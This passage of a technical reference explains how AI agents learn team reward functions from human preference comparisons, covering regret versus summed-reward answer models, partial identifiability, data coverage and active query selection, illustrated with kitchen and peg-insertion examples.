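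The two models agree if both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. This is true in the kitchen, where the regrets of serve + clear and cook + fetch under A are 0 and 1, so the worked example holds under either model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites this agreement as a reason to simulate answers about whole runs by comparing summed rewards. But longer recordings make it harder to tell which moments deserve credit. In the peg task, a short clip usually stops before the peg reaches the hole, so the models can disagree.

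Knox and colleagues also prove that the summed-reward model can fail to identify the best policy even if people follow it exactly and answer without limit. They give three situations in which this happens:

- **The human never errs.** A safe action earns 0, and a risky one earns either 11 or −10 with equal odds. The risk is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice. If the prize were 9, the average would be −0.5 and the safe action would be better. A perfectly consistent human ranks the outcomes in the same order either way: the win, the safe result, the loss. Occasional errors would help here, because their frequency depends on the size of the gaps.
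- **The task can end sooner or later.** If each step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal, it should hurry. Adding 2 to every reward turns the cost into a gain of 1 per step. Two clips of equal length both gain the same amount, so no answer changes, but the agent now earns most by never reaching the goal.
- **Each clip shows a single step.** The discount factor γ has no effect on the total for one step, so the answers cannot reveal how much the human cares about later rewards, even though this can change the best policy.

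Knox and colleagues prove that if people answer by regret instead, and every possible pair of clips is shown infinitely often, the answers determine the set of best policies. Clips made up entirely of best actions have zero regret and all others have more, so the zero-regret clips rank highest and the agent can identify the best actions from them. The proof assumes that people answer by regret, which requires them to recognise the best decision when they see it.

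### Whose regret?

Knox and colleagues define regret for one agent. In a team, it is possible to split it. The human's part is what the pair loses by the human's choice even if the agent responds perfectly, and the agent's part is what its own response loses on top of that. In the kitchen, the split looks like this:

| Human + agent | Human's part under A | Human's part under B | Agent's part under A or B |
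|---|---|---|---|
| cook + fetch | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cook + clear | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| serve + fetch | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| serve + clear | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The agent's part is the same under both objectives, so a human who takes the query to be about the agent's work, and so ignores their own part, will answer the same way whichever objective is true. The agent responds perfectly in both cook + fetch and serve + clear, so this human has no reason to prefer either and may as well choose at random.

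An agent that assumes answers follow the team's return will still draw a conclusion from these coin tosses. As the earlier calculation showed, one answer each way raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.81, and three each way raise it to 0.99, even if the human's objective is B. Acting on A would then earn the pair a return of 1 instead of 3. So it matters whether the person understands that they are judging the pair.

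### How people answer in experiments

To compare the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people online, taught them a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid, and told them what each event was worth in dollars. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants. The average loss was 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses mean that the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 0.57 to the answer a person chose, and the summed-reward model about 0.54. The regret model fits better, but it leaves most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

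The difference mattered more when the researchers learned reward functions from the answers. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often with small sets of answers, while both models always did with the largest sets. The summed-reward model did worse than random driving without a second round of answers, which the researchers had collected solely to help it.

*Residual Reward Models*, a 2025 robotics study, offers a smaller piece of evidence. Five volunteers compared clips with the total reward displayed above each one. In the kind of comparison the study illustrates, most still chose the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect.

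In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked whether people can be led to answer the way a model assumes. They taught groups of ten to judge by summed reward or by regret, then had them compare clips from a different game. Only the training in summed reward carried over to the new game. But untrained people followed regret more closely than the trained group followed summed reward. The researchers suspect that calculating regret explicitly tired people, while judging by it intuitively seems to come easily.

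Preference answers that fit the model better did not always produce a better reward function. When people learned to judge by summed reward and then answered queries about the same game, their answers matched the model better, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited ability to identify the objective.

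They also tried changing only the question, with nine people per group. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers slightly but significantly towards summed reward, compared with asking which path people preferred. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" made no significant difference. In a version of the game with chance events, they asked which path people would rather start with, to favour another model based on the change in expected return, but answers moved significantly towards regret instead. The groups were small, but the results suggest that the wording of a preference query also needs care in a team, where "which is better?" doesn't specify whether the person should judge the pair or the agent.

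### What people expect to happen next

The regret model assumes that people know what the best possible behaviour would be. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) argue in *SP3O* that they often do not. Their answer model scores a clip by its summed reward plus an estimate of what the policy shown would earn afterwards. It therefore assumes only that people have a sense of how the agent in the clip is likely to continue.

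Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, make a related change but keep the term regret, which they measure by comparing the best achievable result with what the policy that produced the behaviour would go on to achieve. In their account, which of two unfinished pieces of reasoning someone prefers may depend on whether they imagine a good or a bad continuation. They report gains on mathematics benchmarks and human preference datasets. These gains show that the method trains language models well, but they are only indirect evidence about how people judge.

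*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether people's expectations of an agent affect their stated preferences. In the paper's model, people judge each action by what they believe the agent will be able to do after training. Participants compared pairs of driving videos, one faster and one more cautious, all showing legal driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. The final analysis had 46 people in each group and used only answers given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crashes chose the more cautious video more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video beforehand.

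They also simulated the consequences in a small grid world with cliffs. When the agent took a random action half the time, answers that assumed flawless control led to an average return of −8.45, because the agent learned to walk close to the edge. Answers that assumed the true level of error led to −7.36. Overestimating the error also lowered the return. When the agent never took random actions, answers that correctly assumed none led to 7.92, while answers that assumed random actions half the time led to only 3.47. However, the correct assumption was not always best, as an agent with 10% random actions did better when the answers assumed none.

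The driving study and the tests by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues share authors with the 2022 work, and in all three the agent acted alone. Expectations should matter at least as much in the peg task, because the human's arm is in the way if the plate arrives too fast. A person who has seen the plate arm overshoot may reject a quick approach that they would welcome from a steadier partner. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people the agent's current behaviour, including its failures, before asking for answers. A person who works beside the agent sees that behaviour anyway, but once the agent improves, the person's earlier answers still reflect what they expected of a clumsier partner.

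## What the answers leave undetermined

Even if the answer model is exactly right and the human never tires of answering, the agent may be unable to work out the team objective, because several objectives can imply the same answer probabilities for every query it asks. This is called partial identification, and asking more queries of the same kind does not resolve it.

### A test for whether the data are enough

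Partial identification matters only if the remaining objectives would lead the agent to act differently. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a test. Write f(R) for the data that an objective R produces and g(R) for the result the designer wants from it, such as the best policy. The data suffice for that use if, for every pair of objectives R and R′,

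f(R′) = f(R) implies g(R′) = g(R)

The test requires every objective that fits the data to give the same result. Here f(R) stands for unlimited data, such as the exact probability of every answer. If the data fail the test, no learning method can guarantee the right result from them.

Suppose every query in the kitchen example shows the human cooking, so the agent only learns how the human compares cook + fetch with cook + clear. Objectives A and B then produce the same answers. These answers are enough to identify the best response to a human who cooks, which is fetching under both objectives, but not the best joint plan, which is serve + clear under A and cook + fetch under B.

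Processing the data cannot repair such a failure. Anything the agent computes from the answers will also be the same under A and B.

### Changes to the reward that answers may not detect

Potential shaping moves reward from one moment to another without changing which policies are best. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, which is 0 in states where the task has ended. If an action a leads from s to s′, the new reward is

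R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, suppose the pair in the peg task earns 0 for lining up the plate with the peg and 10 for inserting the peg, with γ = 1. If the lined-up state has a potential of 4 and every other state has a potential of 0, lining up earns 4 and inserting earns 6, so the total is still 10. If the plate drifts out of line, the pair loses the 4, so it cannot profit by lining up repeatedly.

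A complete run has the same return under both reward functions, so comparing complete runs cannot distinguish them. Shorter clips can be used instead, because a clip that stops once the plate is in line has a return of 4 under one function and 0 under the other.

A mask is a set of situations whose reward can take any value without changing the data. For example, if the plate can never turn upside down, the human will give the same answers whether an upside-down plate would earn a reward of 100 or −100.

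### What comparisons determine

Skalse and colleagues work out what five kinds of comparison leave undetermined. In the table below, noisy answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known β, and noiseless answers always favour the higher return. A step is impossible if the task's rules exclude it, and unreachable if no run from a starting state reaches it. "Equal-start shaping" means potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential.

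| Theorem | What the human compares | Answers | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | clips of any length | noisy | rewards of impossible steps |
| 3.9 | complete runs | noisy | rewards of unreachable steps; equal-start shaping |
| 3.10 | clips of any length | noiseless | rewards of impossible steps; the scale of the rewards; in some tasks, everything except their order and which of them are positive, zero or negative |
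| 3.11 | complete runs | noiseless | at least the rewards of unreachable steps, equal-start shaping and the scale |
| 3.12 | gambles over complete runs | noiseless | rewards of unreachable steps; equal-start shaping; the scale |

Theorem 3.8 is the most encouraging, since noisy comparisons of clips fix the reward of every step that can occur. Its proof compares a single step with an empty clip, whose return is 0. If the human prefers the step with probability P, then

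R = (1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P))

With β = 1, someone who prefers cook + fetch to an empty clip 95.3% of the time must value it at 3.

In practice, the two clips in a query usually have the same nonzero length. Adding the same amount to every step's reward then leaves the answers unchanged, but Knox and colleagues showed that it can change the best policy when runs differ in length. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that when complete behaviours are compared, an equal shift in all returns is also undetectable but does not affect the choice of policy. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limiting clip length to future work.

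Over a complete run, potential shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from the return. If that potential is the same for every starting state, all returns shift by the same amount and comparisons between them don't change. This is why the answers leave this kind of shaping undetermined in Theorem 3.9.

Theorem 3.10 gives a range because noiseless answers reveal more in some tasks than in others. In one example from the proof, one action earns 1 and another earns 1 + γ. The human rates one step of the better action as equal to two steps of the other, which fixes the ratio of the rewards. The kitchen task lasts only one step, so there are no multi-step behaviours to compare in this way, and noiseless comparisons between outcomes reveal only their order. For complete runs, Skalse and colleagues prove only a minimum for what noiseless answers leave undetermined (Theorem 3.11), and the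 exact extent is unknown.

### Why order alone is not enough

Consider an objective C that ranks the four kitchen outcomes in the same order as A:

| Human + agent | Reward under A | Reward under C |
|---|---|---|
| serve + clear | 4 | 3.1 |
| cook + fetch | 3 | 3 |
| cook + clear | 1 | 0.1 |
| serve + fetch | 0 | 0 |

A human who never errs gives the same answers under A and C. If the pair only has to pick the best joint plan, this doesn't matter, because serve + clear is best under both. But suppose the human cooks 60% of the time and serves otherwise, and the agent has to choose without knowing which it will be. These are the average rewards:

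- **Under A**, clearing earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 and fetching earns 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8, so the agent should clear.
- **Under C**, clearing earns 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 3.1 = 1.3 and fetching still earns 1.8, so the agent should fetch.

Noisy answers can give the agent more information than perfect ones here, as they could in Knox and colleagues' example of the safe and the risky action. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the human prefers serve + clear to cook + fetch 73% of the time under A, where the gap is 1, but only 52% of the time under C, where it is 0.1. If the agent repeats the query 25 times, it can expect serve + clear to win about 18 times under A and 13 under C.

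This only works if the agent knows how the frequency of mistakes depends on the gap. Suppose the human instead picks the better clip 90% of the time, whatever the gap. A and C again produce identical answers. Under either objective, an agent that wrongly fits the Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of all six possible comparisons would estimate the gaps between neighbouring outcomes, from best to worst, at about 1.35, 1.2 and 1.35. More answers would only make it more confident in these wrong estimates. It would estimate the average reward at 2.4 for clearing tables and 1.5 for fetching, so it would clear tables. Clearing is the right choice under A, but under C the pair would earn 1.3 instead of 1.8.

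Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise do not reveal magnitudes in this way. Their theorems also assume that the human sees each pair infinitely often. An agent with a few hundred answers may never show the same pair twice, so it has to combine answers about different pairs. The result depends on how its reward network generalizes across similar situations.

The agent can use gambles to learn the magnitudes of rewards without relying on the human's mistakes. It could offer the human a choice between cook + fetch for sure and a gamble that gives serve + clear with probability p and serve + fetch otherwise. Under A, the gamble is better if p is above 0.75, but under C only if p is above 0.97. By Theorem 3.12, the answers to all such questions determine the rewards except for their scale, equal-start shaping and unreachable steps. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability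 in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) introduce a closely related kind of feedback, in which someone compares two policies by their expected returns. Both kinds of feedback require people to weigh probabilities accurately.

### When the human follows one plan

The theorems describe a single decision-maker. To apply them to a team, the designer can treat both partners' actions as one joint action, so that cook + fetch is one of four actions in the kitchen. The results carry over because the answers still depend only on returns. This application and the two gaps derived from it below are original to this reference.

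The theorems assume that the human compares every behaviour that could occur, but recordings of a real human at work may show far fewer. If the human cooks in every recording, no clip shows serve + fetch or serve + clear, and a mask covers both outcomes. The answers then show only that fetching is better than clearing by 2 when the human cooks.

That is all the agent needs as long as the human keeps cooking. The gap therefore doesn't show up in Specified Orchestration, where the human has one fixed policy and the agent has full access to it. It matters when the human changes plan or someone else takes over, because the agent then has to rely on whatever its reward network extrapolates from cooking. The network may well rate fetching above clearing in general, in which case the agent and a partner who serves would earn 0 instead of 4 under A.

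Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about moving a learned reward to a new environment. If the agent can reach very different states, nothing guarantees good behaviour, and the learned reward mostly reflects the learning method's built-in assumptions. A new partner can affect the agent in the same way as a new environment, even if the kitchen hasn't changed.

Showing imagined actions in which the human serves can remove the masking, but the answers may then reflect the human's plan instead of the reward.

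### When both clips share the part in question

A second gap can remain even if the clips show all four outcomes. Suppose the true objective is the sum of two parts, R and h, and the total of h is the same in both clips of every pair. Write R₁ and R₂ for the clips' totals of R, and H for their shared total of h. The difference between their returns is

(R₁ + H) − (R₂ + H) = R₁ − R₂

The part h cancels in the difference between returns. Under any answer model that depends only on this difference, h does not affect how likely each answer is, so the agent cannot learn h from the answers.

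This happens in the kitchen if the designer always shows the same human action in both clips to keep the human's plan from influencing the answer:

| Human's action in both clips | Fetch minus clear under A | Fetch minus clear under B |
|---|---|---|
| cook | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| serve | 0 − 4 = −4 | −4 − 0 = −4 |

The undetectable part h is B's penalty of 4 for serving. This penalty applies to both clips or to neither, so the answers put no limit on it. The human might give serving a penalty of 400 points or a reward of 10.

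In the peg task, too, if the plate approaches at the same speed in both clips of every pair, designers cannot learn from the answers how much the human minds speed. They can fix this by choosing queries whose two clips differ in the feature they want to learn about.

The next table applies the test to the kitchen, allowing any four rewards and assuming unlimited answers. Where the agent uses frequencies, the table also assumes that the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. The last column assumes that the agent knows the 60% figure.

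| What the agent learns from | Best response to a human who cooks | Best response to each human action | Best joint plan | Best action if the human cooks 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fetch against clear while the human cooks, with frequencies | yes | no | no | no |
| fetch against clear for each human action, with frequencies | yes | yes | no | yes |
| all pairs of outcomes, order only | yes | yes | yes | no |
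| all pairs of outcomes, with frequencies | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Which of the two middle rows is better depends on the use. An agent that must adapt to a person with known habits needs to know the size of the differences in value between its own actions, but not how much the person likes serving. An agent that must help choose the plan only needs to know how the plans rank.

### Which behaviours the data must cover

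Researchers who study learning from a fixed dataset ask which behaviours it has to contain, a property they call coverage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study it for several players who may each have a different reward function and who each state their own preferences. Their aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. They define three levels of coverage:

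- **Single-policy coverage** means that the data contain enough information about the equilibrium itself.
- **Unilateral coverage** adds every behaviour in which one player departs from the equilibrium while the others stick to it.
- **Uniform coverage** includes every joint policy.

Zhang and colleagues prove that unilateral coverage is enough to find an approximate equilibrium but single-policy coverage is not, although the algorithm in their proof is too slow to use. The agent can't rule out a departure without knowing what reward it would bring. *Rank Without an Oracle* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier work on two-player games with opposed interests.

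For a team, though, an equilibrium may not be good enough. Under objective A, both serve + clear and cook + fetch are equilibria. At cook + fetch the pair earns 3, which falls to 0 if only the human switches to serve and to 1 if only the agent switches to clear. Unilateral coverage of cook + fetch includes these two outcomes, serve + fetch and cook + clear, but not serve + clear. The agent could correctly conclude that neither partner should switch alone, and the pair would keep earning 3 without discovering that it could earn 4 if both switched. A team therefore also needs data on some joint changes.

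*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent that sees numerical rewards needs only data that cover the relevant situations and actions. An agent that learns from preferences also needs pairs whose differences cover the reward, because it estimates rewards from those differences.

In the kitchen example, let the outcomes be in the order cook + fetch, cook + clear, serve + fetch, serve + clear. The query about a human who cooks has the difference (1, −1, 0, 0), and the query about a human who serves has (0, 0, 1, −1). The penalty for serving changes the rewards in the direction (0, 0, 1, 1). The dot product of this direction with either difference is 0, so neither query gives any information about the penalty, even though the two queries together show all four outcomes.

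Poor coverage also makes wrong answers more damaging. Nika and colleagues suppose someone has tampered with a share ε of the data. Their bound on what players could still gain by deviating grows almost in proportion to ε under uniform coverage, but with √ε under unilateral coverage. If 1% of the data are corrupt, these factors are about 0.01 and 0.1, though the bounds also differ in other terms.

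Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of coverage in four simulated games, with a script that generated preferences from returns using the Bradley-Terry model. One was Overcooked, a cooking game for two players. Each dataset had 960 recorded runs, and these were the average returns of the pairs trained on them:

| Mix of recorded runs | Return in Overcooked |
|---|---|
| expert pairs only | 3.4 |
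| 3 parts expert pairs, 1 part random play | 35.3 |
| 2 parts expert pairs, 1 part an expert with a weaker partner, 1 part random play | 221.8 |
| equal parts expert pairs, experts with weaker partners, weaker pairs and random play | 238.9 |

The gain was largest with runs that paired an expert with a non-expert, which fits the theory. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that expert runs can mislead because expert pairs often follow a fixed pattern from the start, and the reward network may learn to reward that pattern instead of whatever makes the play good. In the peg task, a network could likewise learn to reward one person's habitual opening movement.

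The benefit of varied data depended on the game. Variety made little difference in a game where agents spread out to cover landmarks, and the share of expert play mattered more in a game of tag. The experiments do not isolate variety's effect on the learned reward, because the agents could not collect new experience and so also needed data with good coverage to learn a policy. In Overcooked, agents trained without a penalty for straying from recorded behaviour earned nothing, even with the most varied data.

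*Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that full unilateral coverage is infeasible in large games. Its method chooses the solutions with the firmest support in the data from among those that look good. This would favour familiar plans in the peg task, where two arms can depart from any plan in very many ways.

### When only the sum is identifiable

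Zhao and colleagues split the team reward into a task part, a robot's part and a human's part. Ordinary preference answers depend only on the total, so they cannot recover such a split without further assumptions. If the designer moved 2 points from the task part to the human's part for both serving outcomes, every answer would stay the same.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a richer set of answers would help. The human can prefer either clip, call them equal, or call them incomparable because each is better in a different respect. Many systems, including the one Christiano and colleagues built, discard pairs that people cannot compare. Drago and colleagues instead treat an "incomparable" answer as evidence that objectives conflict.

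For example, suppose one clip beats another by 3 on the task but loses by 2 on the human's comfort. In a second pair, the better clip wins by 0.5 on both. The total difference is 1 in each case, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the pairs alike. In the model that Drago and colleagues propose, the human is more likely to call the clips in the first pair incomparable, because task and comfort conflict.

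With unlimited answers and varied enough pairs, this model identifies the sum of the objectives but not always the parts:

- **With two objectives**, the agent can recover the parts except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. Differences of 3 and −2 could fit the same answers as 1.75 and −0.75, which also add up to 1, if the human is twice as sensitive to conflict.
- **With three or more**, infinitely many different sets of objectives can fit the same answers, even if the designer knows how sensitive the human is.

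The best policy for the equally weighted sum is the same in every case, so an agent that only has to maximise the team's total reward does not need to know the parts. It would need to know them if the human began to care more about comfort and less about speed, or if the designer wanted to reuse the human's part in another task.

The result assumes that the designer knows how many objectives there are and which features of behaviour they depend on. Drago and colleagues also prove that, with two or more objectives, any model that meets their basic requirements gives a non-convex loss, so standard fitting methods can settle on a suboptimal solution.

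### Acting when several objectives remain

Many ambiguities do not change which policy is best. Potential shaping and changes of scale never do. Skalse and colleagues find that, in a fixed environment, most of the data sources they study identify the best policy, including comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise. Noiseless comparisons are an exception because the best policy can depend on magnitudes, as it does for the human who cooks 60% of the time. But in a team, the environment includes the partner, so a guarantee that holds for one of the partner's plans may not hold for another.

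Objectives with the same best policy can also differ in how easily an agent learns that policy. A reward network can fit preferences about whole runs equally well whether it spreads the reward over a run or puts it all in the last step. Zhang and colleagues note that rewards concentrated in a few steps are harder to learn from, so they added a penalty for sudden changes in reward between neighbouring steps. The penalty improved returns in two of their four games, made almost no difference in Overcooked and slightly lowered returns in tag.

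Combining data sources can narrow the set of objectives that remain possible. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each separates some objectives that the other cannot. They also find that most sources leave similar ambiguity in a fixed environment, and suggest collecting data in several environments. In the kitchen, the agent could also observe which job the human chooses, since that choice can differ between A and B even when the answers do not.

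If several objectives remain, most reward-learning methods pick one arbitrarily and act as if it were correct. Lazzati and Metelli object that this doesn't measure how badly the choice could turn out. They also criticise the test from Skalse and colleagues because its only results are pass and fail. The data can fail the test even if using the wrong objective would do almost no harm.

Their alternative measures the loss. For each option, the agent works out how much reward it would lose under every objective that still fits the data, then picks the option whose largest loss is smallest. In the kitchen, suppose A and B both remain, and the human knows what the agent will do and responds as well as possible:

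| Agent's action | Loss under A | Loss under B | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| fetch | 4 − 3 = 1 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 1 |
| clear | 4 − 4 = 0 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 |

The robust choice is to fetch, which loses at most 1, but this can be too cautious. If the agent had reason to be 90% sure of A, clearing would earn 3.7 on average and fetching only 3. Lazzati and Metelli choose for the worst case because in their setting the agent knows which objectives are possible but not how likely each is.

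The result also depends on which objectives the designer allows. If every query held the human's action fixed, the answers would not rule out that the human enjoys serving. Suppose serving gives the human a bonus of 10. The pair could then earn 14 with serve + clear, but at most 10 if the agent fetches, a loss of 4. Clearing never loses more than 2, whatever the bonus or penalty, so the robust choice is now to clear.

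If the agent has to produce a reward function instead of an action, the safest one, which minimises the largest possible distance to the truth, may not fit the data. For A and B, this function has a serving penalty of 2, although the human's actual penalty is either 0 or 4.

Lazzati and Metelli provide an efficient algorithm for only one kind of use, judging how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, and illustrate it with a proof-of-concept experiment. But the worst-case loss is useful on its own for checking whether the agent knows enough to act. If the loss is too large, they recommend collecting more feedback, or accepting a weaker guarantee if no more feedback is available.

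## Choosing which two team behaviours to show

When the answers so far do not settle how to act, the agent has to ask again, and how much it learns depends on the pair it shows. A comparison with two possible answers can give at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss, and many pairs give much less. Research on active learning, in which a learner picks its own training examples, offers several rules for scoring candidate pairs. Computing the best sequence of queries would take too long, so the agent uses such a rule to pick the best next pair, updates its estimate with the answer, and picks again.

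### From random pairs to information gain

The simplest rule is to draw two behaviours at random. The kitchen has six possible pairs of outcomes. In two of them the human does the same thing in both clips, so a third of random queries cannot help the agent tell objective A from objective B.

Another common rule uses an ensemble of reward networks that start from different random settings and learn from the same answers. The agent shows the pair on which their predictions differ most. Christiano and colleagues chose queries this way in 2017, but on some of their tasks it did worse than choosing at random. The rule can also miss errors that the networks share. If every recording shows the human cooking, for example, the networks may all make the same wrong prediction about serving.

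In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) chose the pair whose answer should remove the most hypotheses about the reward. After each answer, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by the probability of that answer under that objective. The total weight lost is the volume removed. In the query about cook + fetch and serve + clear, the human picks serve + clear with probability 0.73 under A and 0.05 under B, an average of 0.39. That answer removes 0.61 of the weight and the opposite answer removes 0.39, so the expected removal is 0.39 × 0.61 + 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.48. In a simulated driving task, the method learned the reward faster than methods that did not choose their queries or did not generate new clips for them.

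However, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that two identical clips get the highest possible score under this rule. Every objective predicts an even split, so either answer halves all the weights. That counts as a removal of 0.5, but the relative weights stay the same, so the agent learns nothing. Bıyık and colleagues explain that volume removal works in practice because the search usually settles on another pair with a good score.

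They recommend expected information gain instead:

information gain = H(p̄) − Σ P(θ) × H(p_θ)

Here p_θ is the probability that the human picks the first clip if θ is the true objective, P(θ) is the agent's current probability for θ, and p̄ is the average of p_θ over all objectives, weighted by P(θ). H is the entropy of a choice between two answers, measured in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

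The first term measures how unsure the agent is about the human's answer, and the second measures how unsure the human would be when giving it. The score is therefore high for a pair when the agent cannot predict the answer but the human would find it easy to give.

For cook + fetch against serve + clear, with A and B equally likely, H(0.39) is 0.964 bits. The human's uncertainty is 0.840 bits under A and 0.275 under B, which averages 0.558. Subtracting that average from 0.964 leaves about 0.41 bits. The next table gives scores for all six pairs and for a pair of identical clips, again with A and B equally likely. Disagreement is the gap between the predictions of a model that has learned A and one that has learned B.

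| Pair | Disagreement | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cook + fetch, serve + clear | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| cook + clear, serve + clear | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| cook + clear, serve + fetch | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| cook + fetch, serve + fetch | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| cook + fetch, cook + clear | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| serve + fetch, serve + clear | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| two identical clips | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

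Choosing at random among the six real pairs gives 0.16 bits of information on average. Varying the human's part does not by itself make a pair informative, because the human would almost always prefer cook + fetch to serve + fetch under either objective.

The two pairs that hold the human's action fixed are worth 0 because B's penalty for serving cancels. If every candidate pair is like this, no selection rule can find one worth more than 0, so the designer has to include some pairs that vary the human's action. Pairs that hold it fixed are still useful for learning the best response to each human action.

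### Learning only what affects behaviour

Information gain rewards the agent for reducing any uncertainty about the objective, even if the answer would not change what the agent does. Suppose the agent knows that the penalty for serving is either 2 or 6. Asking the human to compare cook + clear with serve + clear then has an information gain of 0.41 bits, but cook + fetch is the best joint plan in both cases. The question would take some of the human's time without changing the plan.

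Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that trying to pin down every parameter is wasteful for this reason. Their method lets the designer supply a function f(w, w′) that measures how alike two reward functions w and w′ are in the respect that matters, such as how they rank behaviours. The agent then shows the pair with the highest score:

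score = Σ_q E[P(q | w) × P(q | w′) × f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | w)]

The sum is over the possible answers q, and E is an average over reward functions drawn from the agent's current probabilities. The score is the similarity the agent can expect between two such reward functions after it receives the answer.

In the kitchen, let the similarity f of two objectives be 1 if they have the same best joint plan and 0 otherwise. If A and B are equally likely, two randomly drawn objectives match half the time, so the expected similarity is 0.5 before any query. Asking the human to compare cook + fetch with serve + clear raises it to 0.75, while comparing two behaviours with the same human action leaves it at 0.5. If the only uncertainty is whether the penalty is 2 or 6, the expected similarity is already 1, so the agent has no reason to ask.

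Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of f. One checks whether two reward functions predict the same answers, another compares how they rank a set of behaviours, and the third is EPIC, a distance that ignores changes such as potential shaping. All three experiments involved learning a reward in one setting for use in another:

- **A synthetic task** had rewards with 15 features, 10 of which were distributed differently in the new setting.
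- **A feeding task** had a simulated robot arm learn where a patient wanted the spoon, for later use by a different model of arm.
- **A writing task** had the learner estimate a reward for writing quality from Reddit comments about pets' health and apply it to comments about philosophy.

The new rules beat information gain in all three, by up to 85% in learning rewards that transfer. Matching f to the measure of success did not always give the best result. In the writing task, the version based on predicted answers also did best on the measure based on rankings. A simulated human answered the queries, following the true reward about 95% of the time, so the experiments do not show how well the method works with real people. The method also requires sampling many plausible reward functions, and Ellis and colleagues leave extending it to large neural networks for future work.

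A designer who expects the agent to work with several people could define f by how the agent would respond to each of their likely policies. This would avoid queries about details that matter with only one of those people.

### Aiming queries at what earlier teaching missed

An agent rarely starts with no information. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study a robot that has already seen demonstrations from someone who attended to only some features of the task. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep the cup away from a laptop but forget about its distance from other people. If the robot treats all the demonstrations as equally reliable, it wastes its first queries correcting false beliefs about the neglected features.

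Their robot sorts the features into three groups and gives each a different starting belief. It keeps what it learned about features that the demonstrations covered well, starts afresh on neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have a weight near zero. It identifies the neglected features by how much they vary in the demonstrations, and the irrelevant ones with a language model. Choosing queries by ordinary information gain then leads to queries about the neglected features, because the robot is most uncertain about them. The robot can also tell the human which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

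The researchers simulated an arm carrying a utensil near a stove and a cup near a laptop, with one or two neglected features at a time, which made 20 set-ups. They scored each method by the true reward of the behaviours it ranked highest. On average, the new starting beliefs beat standard active learning by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four queries in one of the stove set-ups.

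Explanations had mixed effects in simulation. With one neglected feature, they helped at first, but performance then declined. A simulated human who looks only at the distance to people gives no information about how to balance that distance against the distance to the laptop.

Twelve people then tried the coffee task with and without the new starting beliefs and the explanations, answering ten queries for each of two neglected features. Both changes improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and they helped more together. Explanations also lowered participants' workload ratings from about 25 to 17 out of 100. But participants did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations, and some disliked having to focus on one feature when they wanted to weigh several. The researchers told participants what the robot should care about and gave the robot the correct grouping of features,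 so the study did not test people's own preferences or the effect of a wrong grouping. In simulation, treating a well-taught feature as neglected initially set the robot back.

In the peg task, the human's own movements reveal little about how the plate should move, so the first queries should focus on the plate. An explanation could also remind the human to judge the pair, not just the agent. Merker and colleagues' robot worked alone, so whether such a reminder would help a team remains untested.

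### Questions for a busy partner

A human teammate has less time for queries than someone who only watches. People took three to five seconds to answer each query in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. At that rate, ten answers take up to 50 seconds, and the human may have to put the peg down first. Bıyık and colleagues account for this burden by subtracting a penalty from each pair's information gain. Their agent stops asking when no pair's gain exceeds its penalty.

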